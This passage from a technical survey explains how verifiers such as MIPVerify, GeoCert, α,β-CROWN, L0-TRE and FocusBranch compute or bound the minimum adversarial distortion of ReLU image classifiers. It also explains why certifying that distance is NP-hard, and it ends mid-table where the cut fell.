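| Constraint 3 | y₁ ≤ 0.55a₁ | y₂ ≤ 0.45a₂ |
| Constraint 4 | y₁ ≤ x′ − 0.45 + 0.45(1 − a₁) | y₂ ≤ 0.45 − x′ + 0.55(1 − a₂) |

The programme is to minimise e subject to these constraints and

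e ≥ x′ − 0.5, e ≥ 0.5 − x′, 1.125 − 2.5y₁ − 7.5y₂ ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make e at least the distance between x′ and 0.5, and the third requires the margin to be zero or negative. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the smallest possible e is 0.4, at x′ = 0.9. With a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, it is 0.2, at x′ = 0.3. If both are 0 or both are 1, x′ can only be 0.45, where the margin is 1.125. Those cases therefore have no solution, and the minimum e is 0.2.

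With hundreds of binary variables, trying every setting is impractical, so solvers use branch and bound. They first let a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear programme that is quick to solve. Its minimum can't exceed the true one, because every solution to the original problem is still allowed. In this example the minimum is 0, which is useless as a lower bound. With a₁ = a₂ = ½, the constraints permit y₁ = 0.275 and y₂ = 0.225 at x′ = 0.5, which gives a margin of −1.25 instead of the true value of 1.

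The solver then branches by fixing a₂. With a₂ = 0, the relaxed minimum is 0.318, and with a₂ = 1 it is 0.133, so d* is at least 0.133. Fixing a₁ in the second branch gives the solution at 0.2. The solver can discard the branch with a₂ = 0 without fixing a₁, because nothing in it is nearer than 0.318. The lower bound has risen from 0 to 0.133 to 0.2, which equals the distance of a known example, so the proof is complete.

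Other distances need only a different objective. For L1, MIPVerify uses one extra variable per pixel, which must be at least the difference and at least minus the difference, and minimises the sum of these variables. Minimisation pushes each variable down to the absolute value of the difference, so L1 needs no extra ReLUs or binary variables. Carlini's group added 784 ReLUs because of the encoding they chose. For L2, the solver has to support a quadratic objective.

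MIPVerify can also handle all wrong labels in one run. It adds a variable for the highest score among them and a binary variable for each label that could have that score. It drops a label from the comparison if the upper bound on that label's score is below the lower bound on another's.

### Why the bounds matter so much

The limits l and u determine how many binary variables there are and how loose the relaxation is. MIPVerify first computes them by interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each ReLU's input from the ranges of the previous layer's outputs. This is fast but gives wide ranges in deep layers. If a range includes both negative and positive values, MIPVerify solves linear programs to narrow it, and stops as soon as it has shown the ReLU to be stable.

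Tjeng and colleagues removed their improvements one at a time and measured the average time needed to decide whether an image had an adversarial example within an L∞ radius of 0.1 for an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs.

| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s |
| Linear programmes from the start, no interval arithmetic | 7.8 s |
| Bounds computed for all valid images, not just the ball | 58 s |
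| One symmetric limit, −M to M, in place of l and u | 4,598 s |

The last change made the program about 1,300 times slower, though it only replaced valid bounds with wider valid bounds. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds for the deeper layers, before the main search began.

Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify found minimum distances under L∞ two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper by Weng and colleagues, so the speedup includes any difference between the computers, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

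It's also the reverse of what Katz's group had found shortly before. They ran Reluplex and Gurobi, the commercial solver that MIPVerify uses, on eight questions about their collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi quickly answered the three that didn't require it to split cases, but reached the four-hour limit on the other five. The two comparisons used different networks and questions, so they don't strictly conflict. But the timings in the table suggest that the encoding explains much of the reversal, since a mixed-integer solver has to split far more often when its bounds are loose.

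The ball's radius is known in advance for a yes-or-no question, but in a search for d* it is the unknown. An attack can supply an upper limit, because inputs farther away than a known adversarial example cannot be the nearest. If an attack had found an example within 0.05 of our input 0.5, x′ could not fall below 0.45, both ReLUs would be stable, and the programme would need no binary variables.

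Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used MIPVerify to compute L∞ distances for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine small networks per dataset. For each image, they first ran seven attacks (counting random noise as one) and passed the smallest distance to MIPVerify as an upper limit. Rounding differences can make an exactly correct limit exclude every solution, so they multiplied it by 1.05 and, if MIPVerify still found nothing, by 1.25, 1.5 and finally 2. The first run could take up to two minutes. If it found an example but didn't prove that it was the nearest, they allowed a second run of up to two hours.

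MIPVerify found a proven minimum, with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, for 88% of the MNIST cases and 84% of the CIFAR-10 cases. That tolerance is a hundred times finer than that of Carlini's group, and the experiment covered thousands of images instead of ten. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, including attacks and test runs, or slightly over one core-hour for each combination of image and network.

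### Growing a ball through the linear regions

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, propose a more geometric method, GeoCert. Each combination of on and off ReLUs that can occur corresponds to a region of the input space where the network is linear. These regions are polytopes (shapes with flat sides) that fit together without gaps or overlaps. Crossing a side, called a facet, into the next region normally switches exactly one ReLU. The decision boundary is also made of flat pieces, because the scores are linear in each region.

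GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and computes the distance from the input to each of the region's facets. It keeps these facets in a list sorted by distance and repeatedly takes the nearest. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, its distance is d* and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds that region's facets to the list. This amounts to growing a ball around the input until the ball touches the decision boundary.

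In the two-ReLU network, GeoCert starts at 0.5. The first region extends from 0.45, where both ReLUs switch, to the decision boundary at 0.9, so its facets are at distances 0.05 and 0.4. GeoCert takes the nearer facet, at 0.45, which isn't on the decision boundary, and enters the region to the left. This adds the boundary point at 0.3 to the list. At distance 0.2, it is now the nearest facet there, so d* is 0.2. The misleading slope has no effect because GeoCert orders the facets by distance alone.

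With 784 inputs, computing the distance to one facet means solving a linear programme under L∞ or a quadratic programme under L2, and a region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs. An adversarial example found by an attack also helps here, since GeoCert can ignore facets farther away than that example.

The method depends on the regions sharing whole facets. Jordan and colleagues prove that the regions of a ReLU network always fit together this way, so the boundary of their union has at most as many flat pieces as the regions have facets in total. When arbitrary polytopes overlap, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension. Even for a ReLU network, the total number of facets may be enormous if the network is large.

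At every step, the distance to the nearest facet in the list is a certified radius, because the ball has not yet touched the decision boundary. This lower bound rises until it equals d*. Jordan and colleagues raise it faster by adding a second term to each distance: the margin at the point, divided by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change. The boundary must be at least that far from the point. In the two-ReLU network, where the steepest slope is 7.5, the lower bound starts at 0.133, the crude certificate from the first section. At the point 0.45, the distance is 0.05 and the margin is 1.125, so the lower bound rises to 0.05 + 1.125/7.5 = 0.2, which equals d*. GeoCert reaches this bound before it enters the second region.

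Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with a mixed-integer programme on 128 images of ones and sevens.

| Network | Distance | Average d* | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ReLUs | L∞ | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 ReLUs | L∞ | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 ReLUs | L2 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 ReLUs | L2 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The mixed-integer programme was faster every time. The two methods gave the same average distances to three decimal places, which is good evidence that both are right, because they search in very different ways.

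GeoCert is meant to have an advantage when time runs out. On a network with 60 ReLUs, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer programme finished within the five-minute limit, but GeoCert had the higher lower bound on every image. On the five images listed in the paper, GeoCert's bounds were between 1.36 and 2.50, while the mixed-integer programme's were 1 or 2. I would discount this result somewhat as evidence that mixed-integer programming is weaker in general.

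The mixed-integer runs tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a result of 2 means the solver had proved that no misclassified input lies within radius 2 but had not yet determined whether one lies within radius 4. Bisection between 2 and 4 might have proved a larger radius. Minimizing the distance directly might have done so too, because the solver raises a lower bound on the distance as it runs.

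### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Newer complete verifiers still use branch and bound but replace the linear programmes with methods that need much less computation. A prominent example is α,β-CROWN, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes as a combination of bound propagation, branch and bound, and cutting planes.

Bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it, and carries these lines through the network to get a linear lower bound on the margin. Take the question at radius 0.15 again, where x lies between 0.35 and 0.65 and interval arithmetic gave a useless −0.125. Over this range, the first ReLU never exceeds the line ⅔(x − 0.35), and the second never exceeds ⅓(0.65 − x). Substituting both lines into the margin gives

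g(x) ≥ 0.083 + 0.833x,

which is smallest at x = 0.35, where it equals 0.375. So the ball is safe, and this time the proof needs no split. The lines do better than the intervals because they keep track of x: where one ReLU's line is high, the other's is low. On this network the bound is exact at every radius, but in deeper networks the errors build up from layer to layer.

The line below an unstable ReLU can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The "α" in the name stands for these slopes, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound.

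If the bound is still not positive, the verifier splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to split, either dividing the set of inputs or fixing an unstable ReLU as on or off. The verifier has proved the property once every part is safe, and has refuted it as soon as one part yields a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states the same rule in terms of satisfiability, where the original problem has a solution if and only if at least one subproblem does.

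Fixing a ReLU may not by itself improve the bound, because ordinary bound propagation treats each ReLU separately and can't use the new constraint elsewhere. The "β" in the name is a multiplier that addresses this by adding the constraint to the function being bounded. Suppose that one case requires the ReLU's input z to be at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, g − βz is then no larger than g throughout that case, so a lower bound on g − βz over the whole ball is also a lower bound on g in that case. The program adjusts β together with the slopes to make the bound as high as possible. This avoids solving a linear programme for every subproblem, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems in parallel.

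The choice of split matters because the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a two-step rule. The verifier quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the lower bound, and keeps a few candidates. It then calculates a better bound for each candidate and splits on the best one. When α,β-CROWN splits the input ranges instead, it can halve the widest one, which is one of several rules in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Splitting inputs this way suits control problems with a handful of inputs better than images, where halving the range of one pixel out of 784 changes little.

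Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that every solution of the original problem satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation don't. BICCOS, a component of α,β-CROWN, derives them from logical implications that appear during splitting. In 2025 the developers added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem's domain that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds inside the network, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

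### Which verifiers return a distance

These methods all work on a region the user fixes beforehand. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the verifier minimises the margin over a ball of given radius and the network is robust there if the minimum is positive. The minimum is a difference between scores, not a distance, so a minimum of 0.375 at radius 0.15 doesn't show how much farther away the boundary is.

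α,β-CROWN, used in this way, therefore gives a yes or no at one radius. To get a minimum distance from it, the user has to run the same bisection that Carlini and colleagues ran with Reluplex. That works with any complete verifier, but it has two costs. Jordan and colleagues point out that the standard procedure can't reuse earlier computation, so every new radius starts from scratch. The questions also get harder as the range narrows. At a radius just below d*, the smallest margin in the ball is barely above zero, and only a nearly exact bound can prove that it's positive.

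Mixed-integer programming remains the direct way to compute a distance. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for formulations that solvers can handle faster, and one of its test problems is finding the minimum adversarial distortion under L1. The formulation requires the target label to score at least as high as the true label. A third label may score higher than both, so the computed distance can be smaller than the distance to the nearest input classified as the target. The smallest computed distance over all nine wrong digits is still the untargeted d*, because at the nearest misclassified input some wrong label scores at least as high as the true one.

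For a small network, MIPVerify is the obvious choice, with its search limited to the distance found by a good attack. It returns the example and the proof in a single run. If the mixed-integer solver is too slow, bisection with a verifier such as α,β-CROWN may get further. Even an unfinished bisection bounds d* between a certified radius and an attack distance.

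## How can the safe radius be bounded from both sides when pixels are counted?

Under L0, the minimum distortion d* is the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the label. A changed pixel may take any permitted value and counts as one change whether it goes from black to white or becomes slightly greyer.

Ruan and colleagues argue that measuring distance by the number of changed pixels suits an attacker who can only query the network, because changing a few pixels is easier than adjusting nearly all of them. They also cite an experiment in which nearly all of 349 people still recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of their pixels changed, which is 44 pixels in an MNIST digit. So it's reasonable to assume that changing a handful of pixels leaves the true label unchanged.

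Counting pixels makes the search harder in two ways. The count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no gradient for an attack to follow. The set of images within t changed pixels of x also isn't convex. For example, if two images each differ from x in one pixel, but not the same one, the image halfway between them differs from x in two pixels and so falls outside the set for t = 1.

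What remains is to go through sets of pixels, and there are many of them.

| Image size | Pixels | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 196 | 19,110 | 1,235,780 |
| 28×28 | 784 | 306,936 | 80,007,984 |

### Two bounds from one search

Ruan and colleagues describe computing the exact safe radius as NP-hard and instead compute lower and upper bounds on it. Their program, L0-TRE, starts with single pixels (t = 1), then moves to pairs and triples. For each set of t pixels, it keeps the rest of the image fixed, tries combinations of values for the chosen pixels, and records the combination that most reduces the network's confidence in the original label.

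In the main experiments, pixel values lie on a grid with a step of 0.25, so each pixel takes four values and each set of t pixels gives 4^t images. A 28×28 image then needs about 4.9 million evaluations of the network to cover all pairs of pixels and 5.1 billion to cover all triples. Ruan and colleagues stopped at pairs for images of this size and tested triples only on digits shrunk to 14×14. A graphics processor can evaluate these images in large batches, which made the program 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network.

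For the lower bound, L0-TRE sorts the sets by the fall in confidence and checks the label of the image with the largest fall. If the label is unchanged, the program concludes that changing t pixels cannot alter it and raises the lower bound to t. If the label is different, the search ends, because the previous round had already ruled out a label change from any smaller set.

To find the upper bound, L0-TRE adds changes from the same list, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes. Some of these changes may be redundant, so it then resets pixels to their original values wherever this doesn't bring back the original label. The number of pixels that still differ is the upper bound.

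Suppose a network has only two labels, so that the label changes when the confidence falls below 0.5 (the numbers are invented).

| Changed pixels | Confidence in the original label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.78 |
| A and B | 0.65 |
| A, B and C | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.49 |

If no other pixel does more damage than C, no single pixel can change the label. Combining the worst changes gives an upper bound of three pixels, A, B and C. Changing A proves unnecessary, although it did the most damage on its own, so the upper bound drops to two. Since one pixel is not enough, the image with B and C changed is a ground-truth adversarial example, which L0-TRE has found without examining the pairs.

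### An estimate at any time

A user can stop L0-TRE after any round and still get an answer, which is why Ruan and colleagues call it an anytime method. If l and u are the current bounds, the estimate is their midpoint and the error is half the gap:

estimate = (l + u)/2, error = (u − l)/2

On one 14×14 digit, which Ruan and colleagues chose as a worst case, the first round gave a lower bound of 1 pixel and an upper bound of 27, so the estimate was 14, give or take 13. They report that the uncertainty fell from 26 to 1 in the second round, when the program tested pairs of pixels. Those figures seem to be the full gap between the bounds, since their formula would give half as much, 13 and 0.5. The lower bound can't exceed 2 after the second round, so with a gap of 1 the upper bound must have dropped to 3 or less, and the first estimate of 14 was far too high.

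Global robustness here means the average maximum safe radius over a test set, which implies no guarantee for other inputs. For 5,300 of the small digits, the estimate was 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 at the end, a difference of less than 7%. The first round took under 0.1 seconds per image on a laptop.

That is a good result for so little computation, but it is an average, in which estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel. A single estimate can be far off, as it was for the hard digit. The final 2.1 is also an estimate, because the bounds had met for most of the images but not all.

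The 2.1 figure is ambiguous by one pixel, because the procedure counts the pixels that can safely change, while the formal definition gives one more. If 2.1 counts safe pixels, an attacker needs to change 3.1 pixels on average. Mixing the two counts also creates a false gap between the bounds. In the example with pixels A, B and C, the lower bound is one safe pixel and the upper bound is two changed pixels, so the formula gives 1.5 with an error of 0.5, even though the answer is known exactly. Adding 1 to the lower bound closes this gap, because both bounds then refer to d*.

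### L0-TRE as an attack

The upper bound comes with an adversarial example, so L0-TRE also works as an attack. Ruan and colleagues compared it with five other methods on 1,000 test images, stopping after the first round. On CIFAR-10 it changed 2.62 pixels on average, the fewest of the six. On MNIST it changed fewer pixels than JSMA, an attack that changes one or two pixels at a time, and two search-based tools, DLV and SafeCV. It changed about as many as the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepGame, the tool by Wu's group. It was also 18 times faster than JSMA and 100 times faster than Carlini–Wagner on MNIST.

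Some of this advantage may come from the settings. Ruan and colleagues ran JSMA as a targeted attack on every wrong label, which tends to need larger changes than an untargeted attack. They also gave Carlini–Wagner only 100 iterations. None of the six averages is a ground truth, so the comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't show how many more pixels than necessary the best one changes.

Ruan and colleagues also used the bounds to compare networks. Among seven MNIST networks, the most accurate one (99.41% on test images) was less robust than the least accurate one (97.75%). For five large ImageNet networks, they ran only the first round. On one image, the reported robustness was 2 pixels for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16. The AlexNet figure is exact, because the first round showed that changing one pixel wasn't enough and found an adversarial example with two changed. But one round can prove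 at most that changing one pixel is safe, so the 15 for VGG-16 comes almost entirely from the upper bound. A better attack might find an example with three changed pixels.

### What the grid can miss

L0-TRE tries four values for each pixel, but a pixel can also take values in between. Suppose the margin is 0.3 when a pixel is 0.5 and also when it is 0.75, so both images are labelled correctly. If the margin can change by up to 4 per unit, it could fall to 0.3 − 4 × 0.125 = −0.2 halfway between those two values, and the grid search would miss that misclassified image.

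To exclude this, we need a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Ruan and colleagues prove that the true minimum of the output is below the smallest value on the grid by at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance from a grid point to the farthest corner of its cell. For a single pixel, this distance is half a step. In the example, the error can be as large as 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is more than the margin of 0.3, so the grid is too coarse. A step below 0.15 would be small enough if the margin were still at least 0.3 at every point of the finer grid.

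The paper's next theorem leaves out this condition and states that the network is safe against any change of up to l pixels, where l is the lower bound. Ruan and colleagues don't report a Lipschitz constant for any of their networks, so a reader can't check whether a step of 0.25 was fine enough.

There is a second gap in the proof. L0-TRE checks the label only where the confidence falls most, and the proof assumes that if any change alters the label, that one does. This is true with two labels but not with three or more:

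| Image | Label 1 (original) | Label 2 | Label 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | label 1 |
| First change | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | still label 1 |
| Second change | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | label 2 |

The first change causes the larger fall in confidence, so L0-TRE would check only that one and wrongly declare the image safe. The program could avoid this error by checking the label of every image on the grid, which would take little extra computation because the network has already computed all the scores.

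These gaps don't affect the upper bounds, because each upper bound comes with an image that the network misclassifies. But the lower bounds are evidence of safety rather than proof, and so are the "ground-truth" images that Ruan and colleagues show.

### A game on the grid

Wu and colleagues give the missing condition on the margin for L1, L2 and L∞. Their grid covers the whole image, and neighbouring grid images differ by a step τ in one pixel. Every image is within half a grid cell's diagonal of some grid image. Each label's confidence has its own Lipschitz constant, and the margin between two labels can shrink no faster than the sum of their constants. If the margin at a grid image is at least this sum times half the diagonal, every image less than half a diagonal away has the same label. If this holds at all grid images, the distance to the nearest misclassified grid image exceeds d*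 by at most half the diagonal.

For an MNIST image under L2, half the diagonal is 14τ. A step of τ = 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 grey levels, would still leave an error of up to 0.14.

The condition can't hold at every grid image if even one of them is misclassified. On a grid path from x to that image, two neighbours must have different labels. They are only τ apart, so their margins add up to at most τ times the sum of the Lipschitz constants, but the condition requires at least 28τ times that sum. A finer grid doesn't close this gap, because both totals shrink in proportion to τ. The condition can still hold at grid images well inside the safe region, so it can certify a ball that stops short of the boundary. A finer grid brings that ball's radius closer to d*.

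Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees don't extend to L0. Under L0, moving a pixel from 0.6 to the grid value 0.5 counts as one full change, so an image may be 784 changes away from the nearest grid image. L0-TRE avoids this by counting pixels for the distance and using a different norm for the grid within each set of pixels.

Wu and colleagues search the grid with a two-player game. The first player chooses a feature, which is a group of pixels such as the sky or a cat, and the second moves one pixel in that group up or down by τ. They take turns until they reach a misclassified image or go beyond a set distance. For the maximum safe radius, both players try to find the nearest misclassified image, so they cooperate in searching a tree of possible changes.

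The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random games from promising positions and keeps the nearest adversarial example. The lower bound comes from A*, which always continues from the image with the smallest sum of its distance from x and its estimated distance to a misclassified image. The estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the Lipschitz constants, so it never exceeds the true distance. GeoCert's improved lower bound, described in the previous section, adds the same two terms.

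In a competitive version of the game, the first player tries to keep the second from reaching a misclassified image. This measures how well the most robust feature resists attack. In an example from Wu and colleagues, changing two pixels can fool the network if they can be anywhere in the image, but an attacker who can change only the grass needs to change five.

In practice, the bounds were far apart. For one MNIST digit, d* under L2 lay between 0.012 and 2.84, a factor of about 240. The lower bound corresponds to changing one pixel by three grey levels. Each step of the tree search took minutes, and each step of A* took minutes at first and hours later. When Wu and colleagues let more of the image vary without allowing more computation, the gap widened, because the number of grid images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Both bounds are valid if the Lipschitz constant is, but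 they are too far apart to use for distinguishing a good attack from a bad one.

### Complete verification for a few pixels

Newer verifiers avoid the grid by using the previous section's methods, bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, which treat pixel values as continuous. The main remaining difficulty is the number of pixel sets, since a 28×28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

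A verifier can reduce the number of checks by letting more pixels vary at once than the attacker may change. If the label stays the same however the 50 pixels in a block vary, then all 2.1 million sets of five pixels in that block are safe. The verifier needs enough blocks for every set of five pixels in the image to lie inside at least one of them, an arrangement called a covering design. In a small example from *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8.

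The verifier Calzone tries to prove blocks of pixels safe, and splits any block it can't prove safe into smaller ones. If it gets down to a block with only as many pixels as the attacker may change, it uses a mixed-integer programme to decide the case exactly, so the verifier is complete. Its successor CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows blocks of different sizes. CoVerD predicts the block sizes in each candidate covering, so it can choose between candidates without constructing them. It then builds the chosen covering block by block to save memory.

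Both programs lose some precision because they let every pixel in a block vary at once, though the attacker can change only a few. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) computes bounds for the number of pixels the attacker can change. Suppose a linear lower bound on the margin equals 1.0 at the original image, and the four pixels of a block can reduce it by up to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all four may change, the bound falls to −0.1 and the result is inconclusive. If only two may change, the worst case is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the block is safe.

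They also tried a simpler shape that resembles an L1 ball and contains all the permitted images. In high dimensions, its volume is almost the same as that of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains those images. But its bound is worse because it subtracts the largest reduction once for each permitted change. In the example, this gives 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is inconclusive. The exact bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

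FocusBranch can also divide the problem by requiring one particular pixel to be among the five changed, leaving the other four free. If it proves this case safe, it has covered all 15.5 billion sets of five that include that pixel. If it can't, it requires a second pixel to be among them, then a third, and so on. Before it starts, the program tests a sample of cases to predict whether choosing pixels this way or dividing blocks will be faster for that image.

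Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, mostly with 100 images each and a limit of 30 minutes per case. They left out images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example within the permitted number of pixels. Adding up their results for all the networks gives these totals:

| Pixels the attacker may change | Cases to verify | Proved safe by FocusBranch | Proved safe by CoVerD with the tighter bounds |
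|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740 cases at five pixels. Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, which the improved CoVerD can't do. The new way of dividing the problem also helps. On one network at five pixels, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 cases, compared with 56 when it could only divide blocks and 49 when it could only fix pixels.

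Together with the attack results, these proofs give exact distances. Eleven of the networks went through all four rounds, and FocusBranch proved all 940 of their cases safe at three pixels. The attack had found examples with exactly four changed pixels for 91 of these cases, which left 849 at four pixels. Since L0 distances are whole numbers, the minimum distortion in those 91 cases is exactly 4. By the same reasoning, it is exactly 5 in at least 99 others.

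L0-TRE aimed at the same result, but these proofs need neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant, and they go up to six pixels instead of two or three. However, they don't reach networks as large as the ones Ruan and colleagues attacked. On the largest network Deng and colleagues tried, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine images safe at three pixels, taking 13 minutes on average. Deng and colleagues didn't attempt four pixels on that network. FocusBranch is also slow to find adversarial examples, so a user still needs a good attack for the upper bound. For AlexNet or VGG-16, only the upper bound can be computed beyond the first pixel or two.

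## Why is the distance so hard to certify?

All the exact methods described so far run out of time on some inputs, even when the network has fewer than 100 neurons. One reason is that certifying the distance is, in general, at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. But that result concerns the worst case, and a verifier's running time can differ enormously between two networks of the same size.

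### Finding an example and ruling one out

Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that checking linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi showed that the problem remains NP-complete even when it is limited to checking whether some input within distance ε of x gets a different label from x. Their result holds for every Lp distance with p > 0, including L∞, and for both targeted and untargeted attacks. It assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files do.

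A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the adversarial example, which takes only one run of the network and a distance measurement to check. "Complete" means we can translate every other problem in NP into this one, so a fast method for this problem would solve all of them. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

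Proving that no adversarial example exists within ε is the opposite problem, which is coNP-complete. A "no" answer has no equally simple evidence. A verifier could output a record of every split and bound in its search, but that record may be exponentially long. If NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists also believe, no proof system has short proofs for every robust network.

A ground truth consists of an example and a proof, and the proof usually takes more computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports on an annual contest in which verifiers are tested on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then bound propagation without splitting.

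On 200 questions about networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, SuperSimple found 33 adversarial examples with a simple attack, as many as any other tool found. But it proved none of the images safe, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed those that the simplest bound propagation could prove safe. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the remaining images safe.

### From a logic puzzle to a network

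To show that the problem is NP-complete, Marro and Lombardi translate a known hard problem, 3SAT, into the search for an adversarial example. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies every clause.

A simple version of the translation gives each variable one input, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, the network computes the penalty

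ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)).

The penalty is 1 if all three conditions fail and 0 if at least one holds. But inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, where they don't stand for a truth value. Each variable x therefore gets a penalty of its own,

x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 at both ends and rises to 0.5 in the middle. The network adds up all the penalties, and its margin is this sum minus 0.5.

When every variable is 0.5 and there are at least three variables, the sum is at least 1.5, so the network classifies this input correctly. An L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around it contains every valid input. If the formula has a solution, the sum at that solution is 0, and the network misclassifies it.

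Conversely, suppose the network misclassifies some input, so the sum of penalties is below 0.5. Rounding each variable to 0 or 1 then gives a solution. Before rounding, the three terms of each clause add up to more than 0.5, and rounding changes that total by less than 0.5. The rounded total is therefore a whole number above 0, so at least one condition in the clause holds.

The ball thus contains an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and one per variable, so translating the formula into a network is quick, and a fast method for finding adversarial examples would also solve 3SAT quickly. The ReLU in each variable's penalty switches at 0.5, so a verifier that splits on it is in effect trying "true" and "false" for that variable.

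Marro and Lombardi use a similar construction to study training. If some of the formula's variables are weights instead of inputs, making the network robust means choosing weights for which no input satisfies the formula. They prove that finding such weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for robustness around a single input. Under a standard conjecture, this problem is hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

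They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attacks keep defeating defences. It may contribute, but many of the broken defences had more ordinary faults, such as unusable gradients or bugs in the evaluation code.

### Is an approximate distance easier?

Weng and colleagues proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that guaranteeing a good approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum L1 distortion of every ReLU network to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. They derived this from a known result about set cover, the problem of finding the fewest given sets that together contain every element.

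The factor is about 4.6 for 100 neurons and 9.1 for 10,000. The theorem concerns growing networks, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

The 3SAT network gives a stronger result when inputs must stay between 0 and 1, because the network then has no adversarial example if the formula has no solution. A program that could estimate d* to within any finite factor, and report when no adversarial example exists, would therefore solve 3SAT.

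The theorems rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every network, but they do not rule out an attack that comes close to the true distance on most networks. On the 64 L1 cases that Carlini and colleagues solved for their adversarially trained network, the attack distance averaged 6.44 and the true distance 6.36.

### The worst case and ordinary networks

NP-completeness implies only that some networks take a very long time to certify (if P ≠ NP). Marro and Lombardi point out that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are in practice. They also mention that the problem is easy for some special kinds of classifier. For example, if a classifier compares a quadratic function of its inputs with a threshold, a polynomial-time algorithm can either find an adversarial example or prove robustness.

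Even networks built from 3SAT formulas are not always hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, built from formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of which had a solution. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four verifiers gave the correct answer for all 100 networks, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues report a similar result for a trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at an L∞ radius of 0.1. MIPVerify explored an average of 1.91 nodes of its search tree per image. For at least half of the images it explored none, because the bounds had already determined the answer. MIPVerify spent an average of 3.52 seconds per image, including 3.44 seconds computing those bounds.

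### What the running time depends on

Only unstable ReLUs add cases to the search, so Tjeng and colleagues could answer fixed-radius questions about networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, a large fraction of which were stable. They also timed the search on two MNIST networks with the same architecture at a radius of 0.1.

| How the network was trained | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Mean time per image |
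|---|---|---|---|
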